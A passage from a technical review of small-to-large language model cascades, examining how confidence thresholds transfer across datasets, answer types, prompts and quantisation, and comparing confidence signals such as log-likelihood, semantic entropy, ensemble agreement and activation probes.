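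Most cascades receive queries from a mixture of tasks. A score with a good AUROC on each of two tasks can have a lower AUROC when their queries are pooled.

### Thresholds taken from other datasets

The best evidence that thresholds carry over comes from Chuang and colleagues. They treated each of their 14 datasets in turn as new and set thresholds using examples from only the other 13, which they chose by sorting queries into 30 bands of confidence and sampling 10% from each. They tested perplexity and the probe trained on other datasets, with greedy decoding throughout. The distribution of confidence had nearly the same shape on every dataset and depended mainly on the small model and the confidence measure. The curves of accuracy against deferral rate closely matched those from thresholds set on the new dataset itself, although the paper shows the match only in charts.

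If scores are distributed the same way for every kind of query, a threshold that defers 30% of the old queries will defer about 30% of a new kind. This is useful to an operator who has a fixed budget and no data yet on the new queries.

But two datasets with the same deferral rate can have different error rates on the answers the small model keeps, and they must if its accuracy differs enough between them. If the model gets 60% of a dataset wrong and defers 30% of it, at least 43% of the answers it keeps are wrong, even if every answer it defers is wrong. If it gets only 10% of another dataset wrong and defers the same share, at most 14% of the answers it keeps are wrong.

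The matching curves are also weaker evidence than they look. On a given dataset, every threshold defers the lowest-scoring answers first, so two sets of thresholds always trace the same curve if the horizontal axis shows the actual deferral rate. The comparison tests whether thresholds transfer only if the axis shows the intended rate. Chuang and colleagues don't make clear which rate they plot, and they don't report error rates among kept answers at the transferred thresholds. As Dou and colleagues point out, no formula turns a target error rate into a threshold, so a certificate for one dataset doesn't apply to another.

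Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested error rates directly. They used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the log-probability of the chosen option as the score, and a limit of 10% errors among kept answers. With a threshold set on the difficult MMLU-Pro exam, Llama-3.1-8B kept only 29% of its answers to the easier science questions of ARC-Challenge, compared with 70% when the threshold was set on ARC-Challenge itself. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B both got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong, and no threshold met the limit there, so they had none to transfer.

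Moving a threshold from hard queries to easy ones therefore caused unnecessary calls to the large model but kept the error rate within the limit. But when Salem and colleagues set a threshold on easy ARC-Challenge questions and applied it to hard ones, Qwen3-4B was wrong on 23% of the answers it kept, more than twice the limit. They used another model's scores to decide which questions were hard.

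They also conclude that thresholds can't move between open-ended question datasets, because a threshold set on Natural Questions kept no answers on TriviaQA. But thresholds set on up to 500 TriviaQA questions kept none either, so the limit could not be met on TriviaQA, and the result is not evidence about transfer either way.

Thresholds have transferred better between similar tasks. In *CARE* (2026), a system that limits omissions in medical summaries, thresholds from one dataset stayed within a 15% limit on another in 19 of 20 cases, and the exception reached 15.5%. The thresholds had been well inside the limit on their original data, which left room for the change of dataset but made them inefficient. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept the error rate on another broadly near its target. But in *Binary Agreement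 for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a correction to token probabilities fitted on one mathematics dataset gave worse calibration on another mathematics dataset than no correction.

A fairly small number of new labels solves the problem. With 25 labelled ARC-Challenge questions, Salem and colleagues could not certify a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B. With 50, the model kept 28% of its answers, with 100 it kept 56%, and with 250 it kept 68%, close to the 70% it kept with 500. When they added the old MMLU-Pro labels to the 500 new ones, it kept only 42%. An operator with a few hundred labels for a new kind of query should use those alone.

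### One threshold for different types of answer

Queries can differ this much within a single task. In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) studied a cascade at Amazon that fills in product attributes such as size or material. For each attribute, the small model either gives a value or abstains, which is correct when no valid value can be given. The small model was Qwen3-4B, tuned on about 9 million examples, and the large one was Qwen3-235B. The confidence measure was normalised log-likelihood, and the test set had about 408,000 examples.

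| Output of the small model | Wrong | AUROC | Deferred at a threshold of -0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no value | 19.0% | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| Category from a list | 15.5% | 0.74 | 27.8% |
| Number with a unit | 21.6% | 0.86 | 32.1% |
| Number without a unit | 19.7% | 0.86 | 22.8% |
| Free text | 21.5% | 0.72 | 48.3% |
| Abstention | 11.7% | 0.72 | – |

The small model was wrong almost as often on yes-or-no values as on free text, but the same threshold deferred a share of free text more than three times as large. Free text probably scores lower largely because it can be worded in more ways. Chuang and colleagues' finding that score distributions barely depend on the data does not hold here.

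Mansoori and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of value and kept all abstentions. The table compares this with a single threshold for all values. The last column, calculated from the published precision and recall, counts both correct values and correct abstentions.

| System | Deferral rate | Precision of values | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 0.7913 | 79.7% |
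| Separate thresholds, low budget | 10.9% | 0.8089 | 79.9% |
| Separate thresholds, medium budget | 15.5% | 0.8128 | 79.7% |
| Separate thresholds, high budget | 19.3% | 0.8146 | 79.3% |
| Single threshold for values | 26.4% | 0.8165 | 78.5% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 0.7553 | 65.9% |

Separate thresholds cut the deferral rate from 26.4% to 19.3% at nearly the same precision. But the paper gives no result for a single threshold at 19.3%, so a single threshold might also have achieved some of this reduction with little loss of precision. With separate thresholds, raising the deferral rate from 15.5% to 19.3% added only 0.0018 to precision. If precision kept rising at that pace, separate thresholds would reach about 0.818 at a deferral rate of 26.4%, compared with 0.8165 for the single threshold. At equal deferral rates, separate thresholds may therefore improve precision very little.

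The larger model was also less precise than the tuned small one, and it found far fewer of the values (68% compared with 90%). Deferral raised precision mainly because the large model abstained more often. At a deferral rate of 19.3%, wrong values fell from 19.6% to 16.2% of all outputs, but correct values also fell, from 74.3% to 71.0%. The share of correct outputs hardly changed. This trade-off suits a catalogue where a wrong value does more harm than a missing one, but its operator could also leave low-scoring values blank without paying for a large model.

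Deferring queries by score still worked better than deferring them at random. With the score, 79.3% of outputs were correct, whereas deferring a random 19.3% of outputs would have made 77.0% correct. Keeping the small model's abstentions was also sensible, because they were right 88% of the time and the large model's only 39%. Even abstentions with a score below -0.2 were right about 66% of the time.

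Mansoori and colleagues estimate that the cascade costs 4.6 times as much as the small model when it uses separate thresholds and 6.0 times as much when it uses a single one. Like Kotte's calculation for UCCI, these figures leave out the cost of running the small model on deferred queries. Including it raises them to 4.8 and 6.2. The change is small because the large model costs about 20 times as much as the small one.

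### Differences between groups

A threshold that improves average accuracy can do little for some groups of users or queries. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested selective prediction with models of that time on five image and text datasets chosen for their misleading cues. In one of these, MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences relate, and models rely too much on words such as "not".

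When the MultiNLI model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, its accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 75%. On the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because the model was more confident in its wrong answers for that group than in its right ones. A cascade with such a small model would defer the group's right answers first and keep the wrong ones.

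Jones and colleagues found that training models to be about equally accurate on every group reduced the problem. With these models, a stricter threshold improved accuracy in each group.

Yao and colleagues found gaps between languages, and in 2026 Salem and colleagues tested language models on a changed mix of queries. They set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC-Challenge questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix didn't change. They defined difficulty by the model's own score, which makes the effect look larger. When they used another model's scores instead, the error rate exceeded the limit in 31% of trials.

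Setting a threshold for each level of difficulty reduced these failures to between 0% and 2% for Qwen3-4B, but also kept fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to keep as many answers as separate thresholds did, it protected the worst group about as well in five of six comparisons. This supports the suspicion that part of Amazon's saving has little to do with separate thresholds. The evidence is indirect, though, because the groups came from the score itself, so separate thresholds for them can't use any information that the score lacks, whereas a product attribute's type or a query's language adds information.

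### Prompts, formatting and temperature

Rewording the prompt can also make a threshold unreliable. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B using a standard prompt, then applied it with two other prompts. A prompt in formal academic language made little difference, but one that asked for step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the error rate.

| Prompt | Threshold | Answers kept | Error rate among kept answers |
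|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | 87% | 7.3% |
| Formal | original | 90% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning | original | 67% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning | set again | 36% | 6.7% |

They argue that reasoning spreads the model's probability more widely, so even right answers score lower. That would explain why the cascade kept fewer answers, but not why more of them were wrong. With the reasoning prompt, the model gave wrong answers that passed the threshold on 13.7% of all queries. With the standard prompt, it got only 12.6% wrong in total, including queries that would have been deferred. So the new prompt probably made the model less accurate as well as less certain.

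Formatting tokens are predictable, so they raise the average log-likelihood. If a new prompt makes the model wrap a three-token value in nine formatting tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, a score of -0.30 becomes -0.08. Mansoori and colleagues avoid this by removing formatting tokens before averaging.

Temperature matters if the software reports probabilities after applying it. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.7 and there is only one alternative, a temperature of 0.5 raises the reported probability to 0.84 and the score from -0.36 to -0.17, enough to pass a threshold of -0.25. If the software reports the original probabilities, temperature affects the score only by changing which tokens the model picks. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 had essentially no effect on confidence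 based on token probabilities. An operator should check which probabilities the software returns, especially after an update.

### Quantisation and model updates

Operators often quantise small models, storing their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. After quantisation, the score usually still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at several levels of precision. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of token entropy was highest for moderately sized models with 4-bit parameters. Several 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter model also had a better AUROC than the original when questions contained typing errors, slang or emojis.

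Cacioli (2026) tested the score itself in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*. Llama-3-8B answered the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions with 16-bit parameters and again with parameters of roughly 5 bits each.

| Topic | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 |

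Cacioli calls these results perfectly stable because the order of the topics is the same in both versions. The values moved by up to 0.04, though some of that may be chance, since the model sampled its answers. The loss was clearer in the clinical study, where the AUROC of Mistral-7B's token probabilities fell from 0.981 to 0.935 with 4-bit parameters and its calibration error rose from 0.15 to 0.26.

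A threshold also depends on the level of the scores, which can change even when the answers don't. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine datasets. Calibration error was worse than at full precision in 58% to 67% of cases, depending on the 4-bit quantisation method. It was no worse in the rest, so an operator can't correct for quantisation by moving every threshold in the same direction. Calibration error also depended on the text sample used to tune the quantisation.

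Average confidence can hide such changes. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found average confidence mostly stable, with exceptions such as a 10% drop for a 4-bit Mistral-7B on one dataset. In a small example from *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which studies models that fill in many tokens at once, only 46 of 69 token positions still cleared a fixed threshold after quantisation.

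Salem and colleagues set a new threshold at each precision, which kept the average error rate below 10% every time but deferred more queries to the large model. With 4-bit parameters, Qwen3-4B kept 76% of its answers instead of 85%, and Gemma 3 4B kept 6% instead of 29%. The extra calls to the large model can therefore outweigh the savings from compressing the small one.

Further training also changes the scores. Amazon's tuning raised the AUROC for wrong values from 0.63 to 0.74, so a threshold set before tuning would have been out of date. Even a small update can change scores on other topics. When Cacioli tuned Llama-3-8B on 651 geography examples, the average gap in score between its right and wrong science answers grew from 0.076 to 0.133. A wider gap doesn't guarantee a better ranking, because the scores can still overlap just as much. Tuning on science questions doubled the gap for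 science answers but didn't improve Cacioli's measure of how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Monitoring a threshold in use

The deferral rate is easy to monitor because it needs no labels, but it can fall when accuracy falls, so an operator who watches only that rate can miss the problem. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, ran an image cascade with a fixed threshold on increasingly degraded images. Accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The deferral rate also fell, from 51% to between 34% and 39%, because the small model became more confident as it became less accurate.

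The deferral rate can also change because the mix of queries changes, even if nothing is wrong with the model. In Amazon's data, a threshold of -0.05 would defer 28% of a mixture of 60% yes-or-no values and 40% free text. If those shares were reversed, it would defer 35%, although the model and its scores for each type would be the same. Recording the deferral rate and the distribution of scores separately for each type of query makes it possible to distinguish a change in the mix from a change in the scores.

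An operator needs labels to tell whether the error rate has changed, and they have to come from kept answers, since those reach users without going to the large model. Suppose the target is 5% errors, and the operator labels 200 randomly chosen kept answers each week and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors. If the true error rate is 5%, a false alarm occurs in about 4% of weeks, or twice a year. If the rate rises to 10%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is about 86%. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample has only 20 answers, too few for a separate check, so the operator needs to sample small groups more heavily.

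Sending the large model some of the queries that the small model kept, and counting how often the two disagree, is cheaper than human labelling. This works only if the large model is clearly better, which it was not at Amazon.

Rerunning a fixed set of labelled queries after every change to the model, prompt, numerical precision or software shows whether the change has moved the scores, because the queries stay the same. For the same reason, it can't detect a change in what users ask.

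When a check fails, the safest immediate response is to defer more. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically. It has a certified threshold for each known kind of input and a monitor that classifies new inputs. It switches to a more cautious threshold for unknown inputs and after an alarm. A stricter threshold won't help if the small model is confidently wrong, as in the CelebA example, or if the large model also fails on the new queries. Mitra and colleagues saw the second problem on a harder image dataset, where severe noise reduced both models' accuracy to below 10%. In those cases the operator has to replace a model or stop answering that kind of query.

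## Do other confidence signals do better, and at what cost?

Some signals detect a small model's errors better than normalised log-likelihood does, but they need more computation, more labelled data or more access to the model. On school mathematics, comparing ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.65 for normalised log-likelihood, but took ten times as much computation from the small model. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations add almost no computation, but they usually need thousands of labelled answers. Asking a small open model to state its confidence works less well than normalised log-likelihood, although asking works well with at least one recent commercial model.

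The table shows what each signal needs beyond a single answer from the small model. With any of them, the operator also needs labelled queries to set a threshold for a target accuracy.

| Signal | Access to the small model | Extra computation per query | Labels for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between top two tokens | two probabilities per token | none | no |
| Probability of "True" | probabilities of two tokens | one short follow-up question | no |
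| Stated confidence | text only | a few tokens | no |
| Agreement between samples | text only | several more answers, and comparing them | no |
| Agreement between models | text only | an answer from each extra model, and comparing them | no |
| Activation probe | internal activations | almost none | yes |

### The margin between the two likeliest tokens

If a model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.50 and the runner-up 0.45, the margin between them is 0.05. If the runner-up has 0.10, the margin is 0.40. The score is the same in both cases because it uses only the probability of the chosen token.

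With only two possible answers, the margin ranks queries exactly as the more likely answer's probability p does, because the margin is p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1. With more options, the rankings can differ. For longer answers, an operator can average the margins over all tokens, as UCCI does, or use only the margin at the token that gives the answer, such as an option letter.

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the margin with sequence likelihood on the same answers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the two did about equally well when small models of several sizes shared the work. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the program could not find the option letter in 13% of answers, so those answers had no margin. The system deferred them first, which used up the 10% deferral budget, so the margin had no effect on which answers were deferred.

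The margin shares the score's main weaknesses. If "Paris" and "It" are equally likely first words of an answer, the margin is 0 even though both lead to the same answer. The margin is also wide when the model is confident in a wrong answer, which is why it was almost useless on the exam questions that Hossen and colleagues tested.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

After the small model has answered, the system can show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is true. The confidence is then

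$$\frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The original answer's wording no longer matters directly, because the model judges the answer instead of assigning a probability to each of its words. This takes much less compute than generating a second answer, because the model reads only a short follow-up question and produces one token.

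The results depend heavily on the model and the task. With Phi-3.5-mini, Chuang and colleagues found that the method worked well on arithmetic problems (MultiArith) but failed on everyday questions (CommonsenseQA). Perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as the score, was more consistent. The method can still be useful for some models. On the three tasks where Xie and colleagues used a version of it with Qwen3 4B, their averages imply an AUROC of about 0.82, but they did not compare it with the score on those tasks.

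### Stated confidence

A system can also ask the small model for a confidence score, such as the probability that its answer is correct. This works even when a provider hides token probabilities. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Anthropic's interface did not return them in April 2026, and OpenAI's did not when reasoning was switched on.

Small open models are poor at stating their confidence as a number. Chuang and colleagues asked for the number either in the same response as the answer or in a follow-up question, and neither version predicted errors nearly as well as perplexity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence a model reports also depends on how it is asked. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, asking for confidence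 as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between the three measures were only -0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of at least 90 in 87% of cases, but in about a quarter of those they chose to pass when a wrong answer carried a penalty.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with two other signals on the same 842 questions about facts and mathematics. They used a measure called resolution. If a is the overall accuracy, and a_b is the accuracy of the n_b answers in confidence band b, out of n in total, then

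$$\text{resolution} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b - a)^2$$

Resolution is 0 if every band is equally accurate. Its maximum is a(1 - a), where a is the overall accuracy. The models got 28% of the questions right, so the maximum here is 0.202.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 16% |
| Activation probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 25% |
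| Agreement between ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 31% |

Stated confidence had the best calibration but was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, because its calibrated values stayed close to the models' average accuracy. A cascade needs that separation, so agreement between samples would be the best of the three signals if it needed no extra computation. The probe may be at a disadvantage because it was trained to predict whether the samples would disagree, not whether the answer was right. The comparison doesn't include log-likelihood.

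Some commercial models do much better. In the educational scoring study, language models judged whether students had shown that they understood a mathematical idea. The study covers 2,100 such judgements, each also made by three human graders. The small model gave its judgement and then the probability that the judgement was correct. Kappa measures agreement with the human graders.

| Small model | AUROC | Different values used | Deferral rate | Kappa, small model | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model |
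|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

Gemini Flash-Lite stated only three confidence values, so an operator had only two thresholds that would defer some judgements and keep others. Claude Haiku's stated confidence was good enough for a cascade that cost 76% less than the large Claude model alone. The study has no results for token probabilities, so it shows that stated confidence can work but not that it beats normalised log-likelihood.

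In one respect, the choice of small model mattered more than the confidence signal. Claude Haiku alone agreed with the graders slightly better than the whole GPT cascade did and cost $1.64 per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $3.50 for the cascade.

### Agreement between samples

If a model is unsure of an answer, it will often give different answers when the system samples several times. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement after grouping answers that mean the same. If a share p_c of the samples falls into group c, then

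$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

H is 0 if all five samples agree, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five differ.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which solves one of the score's main problems. In the earlier *Frankenstein* example, it would put all four wordings of the right answer in one group, so the cascade would keep the small model's answer.

Pishehvar and colleagues grouped the answers using a separate model, with about 400 million parameters, that classifies whether one text implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. This method fails when samples add different details. For example, several samples correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but also included invented facts about it, and the method counted them as different answers. The researchers therefore extracted a short final answer from each sample before comparing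 them.

Semantic entropy had a large lead over the score on GSM8K, but it needed ten samples per question. Its AUROC was almost the same on a second set of 150 problems (0.863). But semantic entropy compared only the final answers, while the score averaged over the whole worked solution, where predictable words can keep the average high despite a doubtful step.

The same study shows that a good AUROC does not always justify the extra computation. On generated arithmetic problems, semantic entropy reached 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while normalised log-likelihood was worse than chance at 0.431 and 0.433. But multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations in the question gave 0.839 and 0.830 without running a model. An operator should therefore check whether a simple feature of the query predicts errors just as well. On GSM8K, however, semantic entropy clearly beat even the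 number of steps in the reference solution, a feature that a real system wouldn't have.

There is less reason to sample when answers are short. Chuang and colleagues measured how many words five samples had in common and found this overlap less reliable than perplexity. Word overlap is a cruder measure than semantic entropy, so a better comparison of the samples might have changed the result. Sampling also misses errors that the model repeats. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma 3 1B gave the same wrong answers so consistently that its semantic entropy was close to 0.

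Pishehvar and colleagues also tried to avoid sampling by checking how often the small model had correctly answered similar questions in the past. On GSM8K, this had an AUROC of only 0.607, compared with 0.872 for sampling on the same 100 problems. As with Nguyen's embedding classifier, using what a question is about worked worse than using how the model answers it.

### When do extra samples pay for themselves?

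Suppose one answer from the small model costs a share c of a call to the large model, and the system samples k answers to every query. The average cost, as a share of a large-model call, is

$$kc + D$$

where D is the deferral rate. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, five samples use half the price of a large-model call before the cascade has deferred anything. It is then cheaper than using the large model alone only if it defers fewer than 50% of queries. With the score, the limit is 90%.

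An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between a better ranking and more deferrals. With a budget of B large-model calls per query, a cascade using the score can defer B - c of the queries, and one using k samples can defer B - kc. Let g be the average gain in accuracy per deferred query. Sampling is better only if

$$\frac{g_{\text{samples}}}{g_{\text{score}}} > \frac{B - c}{B - kc}$$

With c = 0.1, k = 5 and a budget of 0.7, the score leaves room to defer 60% of queries, while sampling leaves room for only 20%. Each deferral under sampling would therefore have to gain three times as much accuracy to match the score. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of queries and the large one is right on 90%, including every query the small model gets right. Sampling could then raise accuracy to at most 80%, even if it ranked queries perfectly. Deferring 60% at random would reach 78%, so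 the score would beat sampling if it improved on random deferral by more than 2 points.

The result is different if the small model uses a hundredth as much compute as the large one. A budget of 0.24 then allows a deferral rate of 23% with the score and 19% with five samples, so sampling has to gain only about a fifth more per deferral to match the score.

Sampling also lets the system keep the most common answer instead of relying on a single sample, a benefit this calculation leaves out. In Pishehvar and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the small model's accuracy rose from 31.2% with three samples to 36.4% with five and 39.2% with ten. The table shows some of their cascades, with costs in units of one small-model answer. Based on parameter counts, they assumed that the large model costs 12 times as much as the small one.

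| Samples | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the score | Signal used to defer | Deferral rate | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.651 | both combined | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.645 | both combined | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.613 | semantic entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
| Large model alone | – | – | – | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |

Five samples were almost as informative as ten. The cascade cost more than the large model alone with ten samples, but with five it was cheaper and more accurate. The accuracy gain was possible because the cascade kept the small model's correct answers to some questions that the large model would have got wrong.

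The fairer comparison is with a cascade that uses only the score, which could defer 73% of queries for the same 9.8 units. The study doesn't report results for such a cascade, but Bouchard's formula suggests an accuracy of roughly 47% to 49%. Sampling therefore probably gained 2 or 3 points, or only five to eight of the 250 problems. The researchers also compared thresholds on these same problems, so the true advantage could be smaller. The costs exclude running the model that compares the answers, although a program could compare numerical answers directly.

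At the prices in the educational scoring study, sampling five answers from GPT-5.4 nano costs 22% as much as getting one from GPT-5.4. The figure is 35% for the Gemini pair and 86% for the Claude pair, and 86% is too high for almost any purpose. An operator that runs the small model itself can process the prompt once for all the samples, which makes sampling much cheaper when prompts are long and answers are short. Running the samples in parallel also avoids most of the extra waiting time.

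A system could also calculate the score first and draw extra samples only for queries close to the threshold. If these are 20% of all queries, drawing four extra samples for each adds an average of 8% of the price of a large-model call per query, compared with 40% if every query is sampled. This would use the extra computation where the score is least decisive, but none of these studies tests it.

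### Agreement between several small models

Different models are less likely than repeated samples from one model to share the same mistake. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, therefore ran several small models on each query. They scored each answer by its average similarity to the others, using either word overlap or a model trained to compare meanings. The cascade keeps the highest-scoring answer unless its score falls below a threshold, in which case it defers.

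Their ensembles contained two or three models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly from before 2025. The large model was Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows quality when each cascade could use 40% of the large model's computation. The comparison column uses the best single small model with the best summary of its token probabilities (sum, average or quantile).

| Task | Measure | Agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
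|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | accuracy | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | ROUGE-L | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French-English translation | BLEURT | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA | accuracy | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

Agreement did best on SQuAD, was slightly ahead on summaries and translation, and did worse on TriviaQA. Soiffer and colleagues explain that most of their small models knew too few of the trivia answers, so the models' frequent disagreements were uninformative. Agreement also required more computation there. Judging by parameter counts, the three models in the TriviaQA ensemble use 27% of the large model's computation, which leaves room to defer only about 13% of queries. Llama 3.1 8B alone uses 11% and leaves room for 29%.

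These results mix two effects, because an ensemble can also choose the best of several answers. A smaller experiment separates them. Qwen2.5-1.5B translated German into French, and Qwen2.5-0.5B produced a second translation that the system used only to measure agreement. The area under the deferral curve was 0.6307 with agreement, 0.6263 with normalised log-likelihood and 0.6130 with random deferral. The gain over random deferral was about a third larger with agreement than with normalised log-likelihood. The second model has a third as many parameters as the first, so it adds much less computation than four more samples would, although comparing the two texts may also require another model.

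Soiffer and colleagues picked the best ensemble and the best token-based cascade from their results on the same data. This favours agreement, because many more ensembles than single models are possible, and agreement's leads on summaries and translation are small. The reported time savings also depend on running the small models in parallel on separate hardware. If one machine runs them in turn, the user waits for all of them.

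### Probes on the model's activations

In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each of the model's internal activations h_i by a learned weight w_i and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i h_i\Big)$$

where b is a constant and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe takes almost no time. It can use the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, or those at the end of the answer.

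In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) added a probe of the first kind to a cascade from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B. The cascade kept the small model's answer only if the probe's estimate was high enough and the chosen option letter had a probability of at least 0.9, which for a single token amounts to a threshold on the score. Accuracy on MMLU was 83.2% with the probe and 82.3% without it, compared with 83.6% for the large model alone. Both versions of the cascade saved 36% to 37% of the computation.

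The probe's benefit did not carry over fully to harder questions. On the science questions of GPQA, the probe deferred all but 21 of 448 questions to the large model, and the cascade saved only 4%. The probe still identified easier questions, since the small model got 14 of the 21 right (67%), compared with 32% of all the questions. By contrast, Chuang and colleagues found that probes trained on 13 datasets remained among their best signals on a fourteenth.

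Alkiek and colleagues give the most direct comparison between a probe and likelihood. Their system, HARISSA, runs entirely on local models and sends doubtful queries to a person. They fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 labelled questions for each medical task and 2,200 for BBH, so that the activations would better predict whether an answer is right. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each answer and compared it with sequence likelihood, the margin and the probability of a special confidence token.

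The tests covered three tasks, each with a single 4-billion-parameter model and with a group of models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. With 10% of queries deferred, the probe left the fewest wrong answers in five of the six cases. On BBH, the single model answered 11.3% of queries wrongly without deferral. With deferral, wrong answers remained on 7.6% of queries using sequence likelihood and 4.9% using the probe. This means that 64% of the answers deferred using the probe were wrong, compared with 37% for likelihood. The exception was MedMCQA with the group of models, where likelihood left about one percentage point fewer wrong answers than the probe.

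These figures don't show how accurate a cascade with a larger model would be. A person received the deferred queries, and the study counts only the wrong answers the system still delivered. A larger model might fail on many of the queries the probe identified.

Likelihood may also have been at a disadvantage. Even without separate reasoning, the single model's BBH responses averaged 325 tokens, because each included a short explanation before the option letter. The researchers don't say whether they divided the likelihood by length, but either way it would depend mostly on the explanation rather than the letter. They don't report the likelihood of the letter alone.

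Much of the probe's quality came from the fine-tuning. For direct answers to BBH questions, its AUROC was 0.752 on the original model and 0.914 on the fine-tuned one. On MedQA's medical exam questions, it rose from 0.716 to 0.840. An operator who trains a probe without changing the model should therefore expect weaker results than HARISSA's.

On MedQA, a probe at the end of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for one at the end of the prompt. But the earlier probe lets the system skip generating the small model's answer when that answer is likely to be wrong. With the group of models, removing this early check lowered MedQA accuracy by 6.3 points at similar speed.

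### Choosing a signal by type of answer

For short factual answers, normalised log-likelihood is the best signal to try first. It beat word overlap between samples in Chuang and colleagues' tests, and token probabilities beat agreement between models on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy might do better when right answers have many wordings, but it is only worthwhile if the small model takes very little compute to run. But if the operator already has many labelled answers and access to activations, a probe is worth testing first.

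For structured output, the operator can use the probability or margin of only the tokens that carry the label or value. If the permitted labels are known, dividing each label's probability by their total avoids the failure that Xie and colleagues found on yes-or-no questions. The program also has to find those tokens reliably, or formatting errors will use up the deferral budget. If the provider hides token probabilities, the model's stated confidence is a reasonable substitute, but only after testing it on labelled examples, because commercial models differ so much.

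The case for a signal that needs more resources is strongest on reasoning tasks. Log-likelihood averaged over a long solution is a weak signal, whereas agreement between final answers did much better on GSM8K, and HARISSA's probe did better on BBH. Three to five samples are a sensible range to test, since ten gave no measurable improvement. Agreement is less useful when a model repeats its mistakes, which seems to happen more often with reasoning.

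For translation and summaries, agreement between different small models is the best-supported confidence signal, though its advantage is small and was measured with automatic quality metrics. It is a poor choice for code because two programs can look alike and still behave differently. Running tests checks code more directly.

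## Can the small model be trained to make its score more informative?

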